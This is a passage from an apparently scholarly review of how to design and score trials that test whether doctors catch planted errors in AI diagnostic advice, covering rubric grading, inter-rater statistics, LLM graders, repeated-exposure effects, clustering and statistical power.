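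A useful experiment would randomise doctors to a written vignette or a simulation, and within each setting to sound AI advice or advice with the same planted error. Comparing how much the error lowers performance in each setting would show how much the setting matters. If the difference were small, researchers could run most oversight trials with vignettes and keep simulations for situations that a vignette can't reproduce, such as a missing examination or a nurse who insists that the AI is right.

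## Blinded scoring against an expert rubric

Doctors in an oversight trial usually write their answers in free text, which someone must then score. The simplest method is to mark the final diagnosis right or wrong. Goh and colleagues used this as a secondary measure. For their main result, they also graded the doctors' reasoning, because a count of correct diagnoses doesn't show how the doctors reached them.

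A right-or-wrong mark also wastes information. A doctor who finishes five cases produces five yes-or-no results, so one lucky guess raises her score by 20 percentage points. A rubric score for each case combines a dozen or so smaller judgments, so luck matters less.

Treatment decisions may have no single right answer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, give the example of a 2-centimetre lump found by chance in a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, a PET scan for one who doesn't want an invasive procedure, and repeated scans for one with a short life expectancy. A marking scheme has to accept each of these when it suits the patient.

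### A rubric worth 19 marks

Goh and colleagues adapted structured reflection into a rubric for their 2024 diagnostic trial. Each of the doctor's three possible diagnoses earned up to 1 mark if it was plausible. For each diagnosis, the findings in its favour earned 0 to 2 marks, and the findings against it another 0 to 2. The final diagnosis earned 2 marks if it was the best answer, and 1 if it was plausible or right but too vague. The next steps earned 0 to 2 marks.

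If the 2 marks for next steps cover all the steps together, the total is 19, which fits the published scores. Doctors without GPT-4 had a median of 74%, or 14 out of 19, and doctors with it had a median of 76%, or 14.5. The half mark presumably comes from averaging two graders' scores.

The table applies this rubric to the man with the torn aorta, after an AI has diagnosed a heart attack and recommended blood thinners. The four doctors and their marks are invented.

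| Part of the answer | Maximum | Follows the advice | Writes "heart attack" but orders the aortic scan | Rejects the advice | Rejects it in brief notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Findings for each | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Findings against each | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 14 (74%) | 15 (79%) | 16 (84%) | 13 (68%) |

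The doctor who follows the advice lists a heart attack, a torn aorta and a clot in the lung, and gives sensible findings for and against each. She chooses the heart attack, which is plausible in a 58-year-old with chest pain, and earns 1 mark. Her next steps are an electrocardiogram, a blood test for heart damage and blood thinners. The tests are reasonable, so a grader could call these steps partially correct and give her another mark.

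Her mistake could kill the patient, but she loses 2 marks out of 19 for it. Ordering the scan, which would probably save him, is worth one mark. Her score of 74% equals the median for the American doctors who worked without GPT-4. She also scores higher than the doctor who found the tear but wrote brief notes.

A harsher grader might give her nothing for the final diagnosis or the next steps, but she would still get 12 marks, or 63%. So under this rubric, accepting a wrong diagnosis can lower a score by at most 21 percentage points if the rest of the answer stays the same. The drop of roughly 28 points calculated earlier for the flawed cases in the Qazi error trial is larger than that, so either its graders gave the diagnosis more weight or the flawed advice also made the rest of the doctors' answers worse.

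Partial credit is still useful because it distinguishes a doctor who considered a torn aorta and ranked it second from one who never thought of it. The first doctor is more likely to change her mind when the next test result arrives. But the rubric measures the quality of a whole answer, and an oversight trial needs to measure whether the doctor caught a particular error.

### How the graders worked

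Before the trial, Goh and colleagues tested the rubric on 65 cases completed by 13 people who did not take part in the trial. Three physicians graded these cases independently, compared their marks and revised the rubric.

In the trial itself, two graders marked each case without knowing the doctor's group. If their totals differed by more than 10%, which is 2 marks or more on a 19-mark scale, they met to discuss the answer and seek a consensus. A 1-mark gap did not require a discussion, although the doctor in the table who orders the scan and the one who gives blood thinners differ by only 1 mark. For the secondary analysis, two scorers settled the final diagnosis separately, which would catch a disagreement about the disease but not about the scan.

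The graders also marked three sets of answers from GPT-4 alone, mixed in with the doctors' answers.

### Weighted kappa and Cronbach's alpha

Weighted kappa shows how well graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It treats large disagreements as worse than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In the simplest version, disagreement is the average gap between two graders' marks. The gap expected by chance is the average gap after shuffling each grader's own marks randomly among the answers. If the shuffled marks differ by 3 on average and the real ones by 1, kappa is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

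Goh and colleagues reported a weighted kappa of 0.66, so their graders' disagreement was about a third of what chance would produce. By convention, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing groups, because random differences between graders affect both groups alike and mainly widen the confidence interval, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether an individual doctor is safe.

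Cronbach's alpha measures whether the parts of a score rise and fall together from one answer to the next. For a score with *k* parts,

alpha = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the parts' variances ÷ variance of the total)

Variance measures spread. If the parts are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the parts' variances, and alpha is 0. If they move together, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1.

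The diagnostic trial's alpha was 0.64, a little below the 0.7 that researchers often look for. If the rubric has five parts with similar spread, the average correlation between any two parts is only about 0.26. A doctor who does well on one part tends to do slightly better on the others, with many exceptions.

When Goh and colleagues left out the final diagnosis, alpha rose to 0.67. This small rise suggests that the final diagnosis correlated less with the other parts than they did with one another. A planted wrong diagnosis should affect the final diagnosis most, so scoring it together with the other parts dilutes the effect.

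A rubric can do well on alpha and less well on weighted kappa. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) cites REACT, a tool for assessing reasoning in urgent care, which had an alpha of 0.86 but a weighted kappa of 0.56. A high alpha is not always a good sign, because a grader who forms an overall impression and gives every part similar marks will also produce one.

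### The diagnostic and management trials

In the diagnostic trial, the 2-percentage-point difference between doctors with and without GPT-4 is only about 0.4 marks per case on this rubric. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it (interval 2 to 30), or about 3 marks per case.

For the final diagnosis alone, the odds of being at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0. If doctors without GPT-4 were at least partly right in 60% of cases, that interval would correspond to between 57% and 86% of cases with it. This range is much wider than the −4 to 8 points for the composite score, which illustrates how much precision researchers lose by marking answers right or wrong. It also means the trial could have missed a useful improvement in diagnosis.

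Goh and colleagues' later management trial, which ran from November 2023 to April 2024, tested 92 doctors' decisions about treatment and further tests. The doctors received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers when new information arrived. Five experts (one member of the research team, two generalists and two specialists) agreed on the rubric for each case over several rounds.

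Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. The adjusted difference between the two groups of doctors was 6.5 points. The experts gave marks for every reasonable point they could think of, and few doctors would write them all down, so the low percentages don't mean that most of the care was bad. Graders agreed more than in the diagnostic trial, with a pooled kappa of 0.80, but kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 between cases.

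The supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* includes one complete rubric, worth 23 marks. In the case it covers, a 72-year-old woman has short episodes of atrial fibrillation after emergency gallbladder surgery, and the doctor has to decide, among other things, whether to start full-dose blood thinners.

One doctor scored 21 on this case and another scored 8. The second doctor decided against blood thinners, which the experts considered the wrong choice, but lost only 2 marks for it. Most of the remaining gap came from items that one doctor mentioned and the other didn't, such as a thyroid test, the patient's preferences and the cost of a heart monitor. The low-scoring doctor earned all 3 marks on the next question, about which blood thinner would be best if the patient did start one.

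GPT-4's answer to this case gave no definite recommendation on blood thinners and referred to the woman's chronic kidney disease, which the case never mentions. On a plain reading of the rubric, the answer would still earn about 15 marks, nearly twice as many as the low-scoring doctor. Goh and colleagues gave credit for good answers but did not penalise wrong ones, so the invented disease would lose it no marks, even though kidney function affects the choice and dose of these drugs. An oversight trial would want doctors to catch natural errors like this one, but this rubric could not have measured whether they did.

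### What blinding secures

The graders in both trials belonged to the research teams. A researcher who hopes that AI will help doctors, or suspects that it won't, may score one group's borderline answers more generously. Hiding which group each answer came from makes this much harder.

However, the wording of an answer may reveal the group, because a doctor who pastes in a chatbot's text also copies its vocabulary and tidy lists. Researchers can check for this by asking graders to guess which group each answer came from. If the two groups are the same size, graders who can't tell will be right about half the time. If they are right 70% of the time, the blinding has partly failed.

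In a trial that compares sound with flawed AI advice, graders can guess a doctor's group more easily from the planted error than from writing style, because both groups may copy the AI's style. A grader who reads the same odd argument for a heart attack in five answers will suspect that the five doctors saw the same bad advice. Graders would be less likely to guess if they weren't told that the trial contains planted errors and if they marked one part of the answer at a time, so that whoever grades the next steps hasn't just read the wrong diagnosis.

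Blinding also doesn't correct for a rubric that favours the kind of answer an AI writes. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the preprint of the management trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that LLMs write longer answers than people do and that the doctors with GPT-4 may have scored better "merely through verbosity alone".

For the published version, Goh and colleagues adjusted the result for answer length. Every extra 100 characters was associated with a score about 0.3 percentage points higher, and the adjustment reduced the advantage of having GPT-4 from 6.5 to 3.7 points (interval 0.7 to 6.7). This drop implies that answers written with GPT-4 were roughly 900 characters, or 150 words, longer. Adjusting for time spent as well reduced the advantage to 3.3 points.

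Adjusting for length lowered the gain by 2.8 points to 3.7, but the true benefit could be higher or lower than that. If GPT-4 reminded a doctor to test the woman's thyroid, the improvement itself made the answer longer, and the adjustment removes a real gain. But if a doctor copied a good list without reading it, some undeserved credit may remain after the adjustment. The rubric capped the marks for each question, which limits how much a long list can earn but doesn't stop a copied list from earning marks.

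Giving doctors credit for statements they copy from the AI is a particular problem in an oversight trial because it can hide harm. Flawed advice about the man with the torn aorta would still contain several true statements, such as how his symptoms fit a heart attack. A doctor who copies them earns marks for her reasoning even while accepting the error.

### Diagnosis, composite score or harm

The four doctors in the table rank differently on each measure. The doctor with brief notes ranks last on the composite score. Both doctors who wrote "heart attack" fail if only the first-choice diagnosis is marked, including the one who ordered the scan. Only the doctor who followed the advice fails if the measure is whether the patient would have received the blood thinners.

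In the management trial, too, the harm ratings did not follow the composite score. Doctors with GPT-4 gave more complete answers, but there is no clear sign that their answers were less dangerous. One blinded reviewer rated the potential harm of every response. He judged that 7.7% of responses in the group with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% in the group without it. He considered harm highly likely in 4.2% of responses with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it, and moderately likely in 8.5% and 11.4%, respectively.

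In *Better Together*, a press release from one of the hospitals involved, Mitchell (2025) said that doctors using chatbots had "made safer decisions". The harm ratings don't support this. They don't rule it out either, because they come from an exploratory analysis with a single reviewer, and severe harm was too rare for a modest difference to show.

A correct final diagnosis can follow unsafe decisions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, had AI systems work through 96 real cardiology admissions in stages, without doctors, and asked clinicians to rate a sample of the decisions. Among the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, an estimated 55.2% included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm (interval 42.9 to 66.9). One of the stronger systems, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs,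 but 35.2% of those successful runs included such a decision. Doctors who work with AI may behave differently, but a score based only on the final diagnosis would miss any harmful decisions they made earlier in a case.

Harm is closer to the purpose of oversight, but clinicians find it hard to agree on. In Chen and colleagues' study, ten clinically trained annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was low (kappa 0.16). They differed over which omissions mattered and how soon a doctor needed to act.

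Researchers can also give dangerous mistakes more weight in the score. *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians* reports such a comparison for blood tests that show disturbances in the body's acidity. The highest weight went to false reassurance when a patient had more than one disturbance at once. ChatGPT's average harm score was 0.184 and the physicians' was 0.064, but the median was 0 for both, so a minority of cases produced the whole difference. The result depends heavily on how those few cases are weighted, so researchers should set the weights before they see any answers.

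Planting errors avoids much of the disagreement about harm. Because the researchers know the error, they can decide in advance which action would let it reach the patient and which would stop it. For the man with the torn aorta, graders would record whether the doctor gave blood thinners and whether she ordered the scan. Two graders should rarely differ on either question. Recording these actions is probably the best main measure for an oversight trial, with the composite score reported beside it to show how the advice affected the rest of the doctor's reasoning. The drawback is that yes-or-no results need more doctors or more cases than the composite score does to give an equally precise answer.

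### LLMs as graders

Expert grading is slow. Agha and colleagues expect a clinician to take 15 to 20 minutes to grade each answer on their detailed scale. At 15 minutes per case, two graders would need about 120 hours between them to grade the 244 cases in the diagnostic trial. An LLM could do this much faster and could replace them if its marks were good enough.

Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (*Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, 2026) had four LLMs score 122 short summaries that medical students had written about virtual patients. Two experts had already scored the summaries and resolved their disagreements. Each model scored every summary five times with each of four prompt styles.

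The larger models marked very consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical marks every time, with a kappa of at least 0.99 between runs. The models agreed less closely with the experts. With the best prompt, which included three marked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude matched the experts' mark exactly 71% of the time and GPT-4o 67%. Mistral Large did best at 77%, although it was less consistent than Claude.

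High repeatability can make an LLM's scores seem more reliable than they are. If the LLM misreads a rubric, running it five times will mostly produce the same misreading, whereas a second human grader may notice the problem.

The models agreed with the experts more on yes-or-no items, such as whether the summary was factually accurate, than on three-level items that required more judgment. Without examples, GPT-4o had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.24 on how well students had turned raw details into medical concepts. Examples and step-by-step reasoning raised this to 0.65. Stadler and colleagues ran their tests in mid-2025, so current models may do better, but a short student summary is easier to mark than a doctor's full answer.

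Other comparisons also suggest that LLM graders do worst where judgment matters most. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, ChatGPT-4 gave students a median of 6 out of 6 for managing the patient, while physicians gave them 4, and their total scores showed essentially no agreement. If ChatGPT-4 had been equally generous to everyone, its scores could still be used to compare trial groups, but they did not show which students the physicians thought were better.

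Chen and colleagues' automated judge erred in the other direction, rating 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, against 23.5% by the clinicians' standard. The kappa for its agreement with the clinicians was 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable and 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe.

LLM graders may also favour text written by LLMs. Agha and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges prefer AI-written clinical plans, and that a model's bias towards its own family shifted scores by as much as 10 points on one medical benchmark. In an oversight trial, a grader with this preference would give higher scores to the doctors who copied most from the advice, including those who copied the error.

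In their own study, whose results they expect in winter 2027, Agha and colleagues will not let any model judge models from its own family. They will use an LLM judge at scale only if its weighted kappa with human experts is at least 0.60 and it passes a second test of agreement. The human graders in the diagnostic trial, with a kappa of 0.66, would have met the first requirement.

An oversight trial could apply the same standard to its pilot answers, checking separately those written after flawed advice. The evidence so far suggests that an LLM could help check whether each doctor ordered the scan or gave the blood thinners, provided it comes from a different developer than the LLM that gave the advice. Experts would still need to grade the reasoning and any answer on which they and the LLM disagreed.

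## Repeated exposure, randomisation and sample size

By the time a doctor in an oversight trial gives her sixth answer, she has read the AI's advice on five other patients, which may have changed how she reads the advice on the sixth. Her sixth answer is therefore not a fresh measurement like her first, however carefully graders score it.

A clinician who has already seen the system's advice may trust it more after a run of sensible recommendations, or less after an absurd one. She may also have noticed where the system tends to go wrong and now check only those points, so that her trust better matches its accuracy.

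*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help, more than half of them in medicine. Every trial had some participants who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or lingered after the researchers took it away.

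The count is approximate because an AI tool searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data. One person checked the extracted data and corrected the tool's answer on repeated exposure 36 times. Even if the true number were twice as high, most trials would still not have addressed repeated exposure. The review also covers only trials that compared assisted with unassisted decisions, so it excludes trials like the Qazi error trial, in which both groups received advice.

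### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each comparing how doctors with different histories of AI use would do on the same case, at position *t* in the series. The last column of the table gives an invented example for the 20th case. Doctors who have never had the AI score 70%, those who get advice for the first time score 78%, those who have had advice on every case score 66%, and those who had it for 19 cases and then lost it score 65%.

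| Effect | Comparison on case *t* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Advice on every case so far, against none at all | 66 − 70 = −4 |
| Immediate (δ) | Advice for the first time, against none at all | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Habituation (Δ) | Advice on every case so far, against advice for the first time | 66 − 78 = −12 |
| Skilling (λ) | Advice on every case until this one, against none at all | 65 − 70 = −5 |

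The first three are linked by an identity:

τ = δ + Δ

The equation holds because the first-time users' score, 78%, is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. In the example, −4 = 8 − 12.

A doctor has had no time to habituate on the first case, so the global and immediate effects are equal. If both were +10 points, a short trial would show that the AI helps, even though it does harm by the 20th case. A trial that compared only regular users with non-users on the 20th case would show the harm, but not that the same advice still helps a doctor who is new to it.

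The global effect has fallen by 14 points, from +10 to −4. Habituation accounts for 12 of those points, and the other 2 come from the fall in the immediate effect from +10 to +8. Earlier use of the AI did not cause that 2-point fall. The doctors may have become more practised at the task and so have less to gain from advice, or the later patients may be different.

A habituation effect of −12 could mean that the doctors began to accept all the advice, or that they grew so tired of it that they ignored it even when it was right. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out which. Planted errors offer another way to tell, because over-reliance would lower scores on cases with flawed advice, while under-reliance would lower scores on cases with sound advice.

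Another worry is that doctors lose the ability to work without the AI, which the skilling effect measures. A value of −5 would be evidence of this loss, while a positive value would mean that they had learned something from the advice and kept it.

These definitions assume an algorithm that stays the same throughout the trial and gives a single recommendation per case. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that LLMs usually don't meet these assumptions, because their answers depend on what the user types and can adapt to that user over time. Recommendations that researchers fix in advance, as Qazi and colleagues did, come much closer to meeting them.

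### Randomising clinicians, cases or starting times

Most of the trials in the review (189 of 274) randomised the decision-makers, so that each person either always or never had the algorithm, or had it for set periods in a random order. If each doctor stays in one group throughout, the comparison measures the global effect directly and makes good use of a small number of doctors. But after the first case, no doctor is seeing the advice for the first time, so this design can't separate the immediate effect from habituation.

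Another 52 trials randomised individual decisions, so a doctor might receive advice for her first and fourth patients but not the others. This design has the advantage of comparing each doctor with herself, but it gives a biased estimate of the global effect if she adapts her behaviour.

To see why, suppose that doctors trust the AI more as they use it. Seeing its advice makes a doctor 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it on first use, and 30 points more likely after long use on every case. The decisions are yes or no, and the AI is right 90% of the time. For the regular user, the extra agreement adds 27 points of accuracy from the cases where the AI is right (0.9 × 30) and subtracts 3 from those where it is wrong (0.1 × 30), so the true global effect is a gain of 24 points.

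In a trial that randomises cases, the clinician has advice on only half of them, so she becomes half as habituated and her agreement rises by 20 points instead of 30. By the same arithmetic, the trial shows a gain of 18 − 2, or 16 points, and running it for longer doesn't close the gap.

The cases where the AI is wrong matter most for human oversight. In those cases, the regular user's accuracy falls by 30 points, but the trial would show a fall of only 20. A hospital that switched the system on for every patient would get more benefit than the trial suggested, but also more harm from each wrong recommendation.

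The numbers are invented, but the model is one of three that Wang and Baiocchi analyse. In another, doctors lose trust each time the advice proves wrong. Doctors who get advice on only half of their cases see fewer mistakes than regular users would, so they stay more trusting. If the advice is right more than half the time, the trial then makes the system look better than it would be in regular use. In the third model, doctors gradually learn when to follow the advice, and a trial that randomises cases understates the benefit because they have had less practice. The models are deliberately simple, and they show the direction of the bias under each kind of adaptation but not its size among real doctors.

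Wang and Baiocchi's alternative is a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomises doctors to start or stop receiving AI advice at different times. With six cases, some doctors would have advice throughout and some never. Others would start receiving it at any point from the second case to the sixth and keep it to the end. Another group would start with advice and lose it at one of those points.

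On the fourth case, the researchers could estimate the immediate effect of advice by comparing doctors who had just started receiving it with those still waiting for it. They could estimate habituation by comparing doctors who had received advice all along with those who had just started, and the skilling effect by comparing doctors who had just lost advice with those still waiting.

The double wedge requires a much larger trial. Six cases require 12 different schedules, so the 44 doctors in the Qazi error trial would average fewer than four per schedule. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, small trials often estimated the true global effect more accurately by randomising cases, because the resulting bias was smaller than the extra random error of the double wedge. The double wedge became more accurate at about 175 participants when trust grew strongly with use, and at about 3,700 when it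 grew weakly. The median trial in their review had 89 participants.

Researchers who mainly want to know whether familiarity makes doctors miss errors could use a simpler design. They could give every doctor the same case with flawed advice, showing it first to half of them and after a run of sound advice to the rest. Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment lacked this comparison.

### Doctors who saw the outcomes

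Doctors' trust in AI can come to match its accuracy better only if they learn from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, made this unusually easy by telling doctors after each treatment decision whether the patient had recovered. In two experiments, 223 physicians recruited online each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

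| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Share treated, "high" label | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Share treated, "low" label | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Judged effectiveness, "high" label (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "low" label (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct judgment for both labels | 50 | 0 |

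The doctors followed the labels in both experiments, and after 60 patients they still believed that the drug worked better in those labelled "high". In Experiment 2 they also believed that an ineffective drug worked. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among ordinary internet users.

In Experiment 1, the doctors' own decisions made the labels look right. The doctors treated more of the "high" patients, so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of "high" patients would get better, against 48% of "low" patients. To detect this effect, a doctor had to look at treated and untreated patients separately, but the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated. Something similar could happen in a hospital where doctors act on an AI's predictions and then judge the AI by the results.

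Experiment 2 is harder to excuse in this way, because 70% of patients recovered whatever the doctor did. The doctors also had a fair number of untreated patients to learn from, around 6 or 7 labelled "high" and 19 labelled "low".

It is less clear that this was automation bias. Vinas and colleagues had no group whose labels came from a human expert, so the doctors might have trusted any official-looking classification. The disease and the drug were both invented, so the doctors also had no medical knowledge to check the labels against. Vinas and colleagues concede that following the system may have been reasonable for someone who knew nothing else, but point out that this would not excuse the mistaken judgments of how well the drug worked.

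The treatment rates are averages over all 60 patients, so they can't show whether the doctors were relying on the labels less by the end, but the final judgments suggest that the doctors learned far too little. This matters for Wang and Baiocchi's model of falling trust, which applies only if doctors find out that the advice was wrong before they see the next case. A doctor who works through six vignettes without learning the answers has even less information for judging the advice.

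### The same cases twice in one day

Wang and Baiocchi counted 21 trials in which everyone answered first unaided and then with advice, so nothing was randomised. A recent example is the orthopaedic study described earlier, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, which had 42 doctors and 40 cases.

The average accuracy of the 27 mid-career doctors rose from 42.2% to 68.8%, and that of the 15 senior doctors from 58.7% to 83.3%. These gains of about 25 points include any benefit from having already seen the cases. The doctors may also have been tired by the second round or reluctant to change their first answers, and either would make the LLM look less useful than it was.

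The LLM probably caused most of the 25-point rise in accuracy. The diseases were rare, the doctors could not look anything up between rounds, and a second look alone seems very unlikely to have helped that much. But without a group that answered twice unaided, we can't tell whether the LLM raised accuracy by 15 points or 30.

The averages also hide the most interesting cases for an oversight trial, those in which the model's first-choice diagnosis was wrong. This happened in four of the 40 cases, so the 42 doctors gave up to 168 answers after seeing a wrong diagnosis. If half of those doctors had repeated the round without advice, the researchers could have distinguished the damage done by wrong suggestions from ordinary changes of mind.

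If doctors diagnosed the same cases with and without the LLM, reversing the order for half of them wouldn't solve the problem. A doctor who has read the LLM's diagnosis of a rare bone disease can't then diagnose the case as though she hadn't. She would need either a long gap before seeing the case again or a different set of cases.

### Why 264 answers count as 176

If all 44 doctors in the Qazi error trial completed all six cases, they gave 264 answers. These contain less information than one answer from each of 264 doctors would, because answers from the same doctor tend to be similar in quality, which statisticians call clustering.

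The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how similar scores from the same doctor are. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between doctors. At 0, two answers by the same doctor are no more alike than answers by two different doctors. At 1, a doctor gets the same score on every case, so a second case adds no information.

When researchers randomise doctors and each completes *m* cases, the loss of information is

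design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

With six cases each and an ICC of 0.10, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.10, or 1.5. Dividing 264 by 1.5 gives 176, so the 264 answers carry as much information as 176 independent ones.

Recruiting more doctors therefore helps more than giving each doctor more cases. Doubling the number of doctors to 88 doubles the effective sample size to 352 independent answers. Doubling the cases to 12 per doctor collects the same total number of answers, but it raises the design effect to 2.1, so the effective sample size is only 251. At this ICC, one doctor can never contribute the equivalent of more than ten independent answers, however many cases they complete.

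The ICC of 0.10 is an assumption, the midpoint of the range 0.05 to 0.15 that Goh and colleagues used to plan their diagnostic trial. It may be too low for some trials. In *Bridging the experience gap* (Yang, Zhang and Wang, 2026), 48 anaesthetists in a Chinese hospital each answered 20 written scenarios. Sixteen of the 32 junior doctors had help from the LLM DeepSeek-R1, whose advice contained planted errors in five scenarios. The ICC was between 0.40 and 0.44, depending on whether graders scored accuracy, completeness or safety. With 20 answers per doctor, this gives a design effect of almost 9, so the trial's 960 answers are equivalent to about 110 independent ones.

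Clustering increases precision if each doctor receives both sound and flawed advice, because her general ability affects both sets of answers and cancels out of the comparison. In a balanced trial with an ICC of 0.10, the design effect would be 1 − 0.10, so 264 answers would give as much precision as about 293 independent ones. This is the main statistical reason for randomising cases, but researchers have to weigh it against the bias from doctors changing their behaviour.

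Researchers usually deal with clustering by fitting a mixed-effects model, which describes each score as a sum:

score = average + effect of the group + this doctor's level + this case's difficulty + leftover variation

The trial is designed to estimate the effect of the group. The model treats the doctors' levels and the cases' difficulties as random draws from wider populations, so it estimates only how much they vary. Goh and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used models of this form. Without the term for the doctor, a model would treat 264 answers as independent and produce too narrow a confidence interval.

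### The smallest difference a trial can detect

The power of a trial is the chance that it will produce a statistically significant result if there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two groups, the smallest difference that a trial can detect with that power is roughly

2.8 × √(SD₁² ÷ *n*₁ + SD₂² ÷ *n*₂)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores in each group, and *n* is the effective number of independent answers in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power.

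Goh and colleagues planned for an SD of 16.2 points in both groups. With 88 independent answers per group, the formula gives 6.8 points, so a trial the size of the Qazi error trial should detect a difference of about 7 points. This is close to Goh and colleagues' own calculation, which gave more than 80% power to detect a difference of 8 points with 200 to 250 completed cases.

The actual scores in the Qazi error trial varied more than that. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports SDs of 19.7 points with sound advice and 30.5 with flawed advice. These SDs raise the smallest detectable difference to about 11 points.

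| ICC | Independent answers | SD of 16.2 in both groups | SDs of 19.7 and 30.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 264 | 5.6 points | 8.9 points |
| 0.10 | 176 | 6.8 points | 10.8 points |
| 0.40 | 88 | 9.7 points | 15.3 points |

The 14-point difference that Qazi and colleagues found is above the threshold at an ICC of 0.10, but a trial of this size could easily miss a 7-point difference. If their doctors had been as consistent as the anaesthetists, even 14 points would have been hard to detect. The published interval, 5.7 points either side of the estimate, is a little narrower than any row of the table implies, probably because their statistical model could remove the variation in raw scores that came from some cases being harder than others.

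The same formula helps in interpreting results that are not significant. In the anaesthesia trial, junior doctors with the LLM averaged 86.0% for accuracy and senior doctors without it averaged 91.7%, a difference that was not significant. But each group's 320 answers were worth only about 37 independent ones, so the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more, and its result does not show that the juniors with the LLM were as accurate as the seniors.

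The trial was also too small to reveal much about changes in trust. Because Qazi and colleagues presented the cases in random order, they could in principle compare how doctors coped with an error in their first case and in their sixth. But the 66 flawed answers were spread over six positions, which leaves about 11 for each. At an SD of 30.5, they could detect only a change of about 36 points or more.

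### Why mixing flawed and sound cases widens the spread

By the earlier estimate, doctors in the flawed-advice group scored about 62% on their three flawed cases and 85% on the three sound ones. Pooling two sets of scores with different averages gives a wider spread than either set has alone:

variance of the pooled scores = average variance within each set + ¼ × (difference between the averages)²

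If the scores in both sets had the control group's SD of 19.7, pooling them would give an SD of about 23. The reported SD is 30.5, so the scores on the flawed cases must also have varied more among themselves, with an SD of about 35. This is plausible because a doctor who catches the error, or never opens the advice, can get nearly full marks, while one who accepts the error may lose most of the marks.

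Mixing the cases therefore adds variation as well as diluting the effect. Analysing only the three altered cases in both groups would avoid both problems, although it would discard half of the answers. At an ICC of 0.10, each group's 66 answers would be equivalent to 55 independent ones, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 15 points. The expected difference would double from 14 points to 28, well above what the trial could detect. This would still be true at an ICC of 0.40, where the smallest detectable difference would be about 18 points.

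Cases with sound advice are still worth including. Without them, doctors might realise that all the advice was bad, and the researchers couldn't tell whether those who rejected the errors had checked carefully or were rejecting everything.

### Six cases, however many doctors

Adding doctors to a trial makes its results more precise for the cases it used but gives no information about other cases. Doctors who missed a planted error about a heart attack might have caught one about pneumonia.

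The usual mixed-effects model deals with only part of this. Its term for each case allows some cases to be harder than others, but the model assumes that flawed advice lowers scores by the same amount in every case. That is unlikely, because some planted errors are much easier to spot than others. Researchers can add a term that lets the effect vary between cases, but three flawed cases provide very little data for estimating that variation.

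Suppose that flawed advice lowers scores by an average of 28 points across all the cases researchers might have written, and that the drop varies between cases with an SD of 15 points. The average drop in three randomly chosen cases would then have a standard error of 15 ÷ √3, or 8.7 points. Even with a million doctors, the estimate for cases in general could easily be 17 points too high or too low. With 30 flawed cases, the margin would shrink to about 5 points.

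Researchers use few cases because doctors have little time. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) used only eight cases so that enough physicians would be willing to finish. A panel of radiologists chose the eight to represent different diseases and levels of difficulty. This makes a badly unbalanced set less likely, but eight cases are still a small sample of radiology.

The doctors don't all have to see the same cases, however. If researchers wrote 60 cases and gave each doctor a random six, the trial would take no more of the doctors' time and its result would apply much more widely. The researchers would have more work to do, because they would need 60 rubrics and, for every case that might carry flawed advice, an error that experts agreed was wrong and possible to catch.

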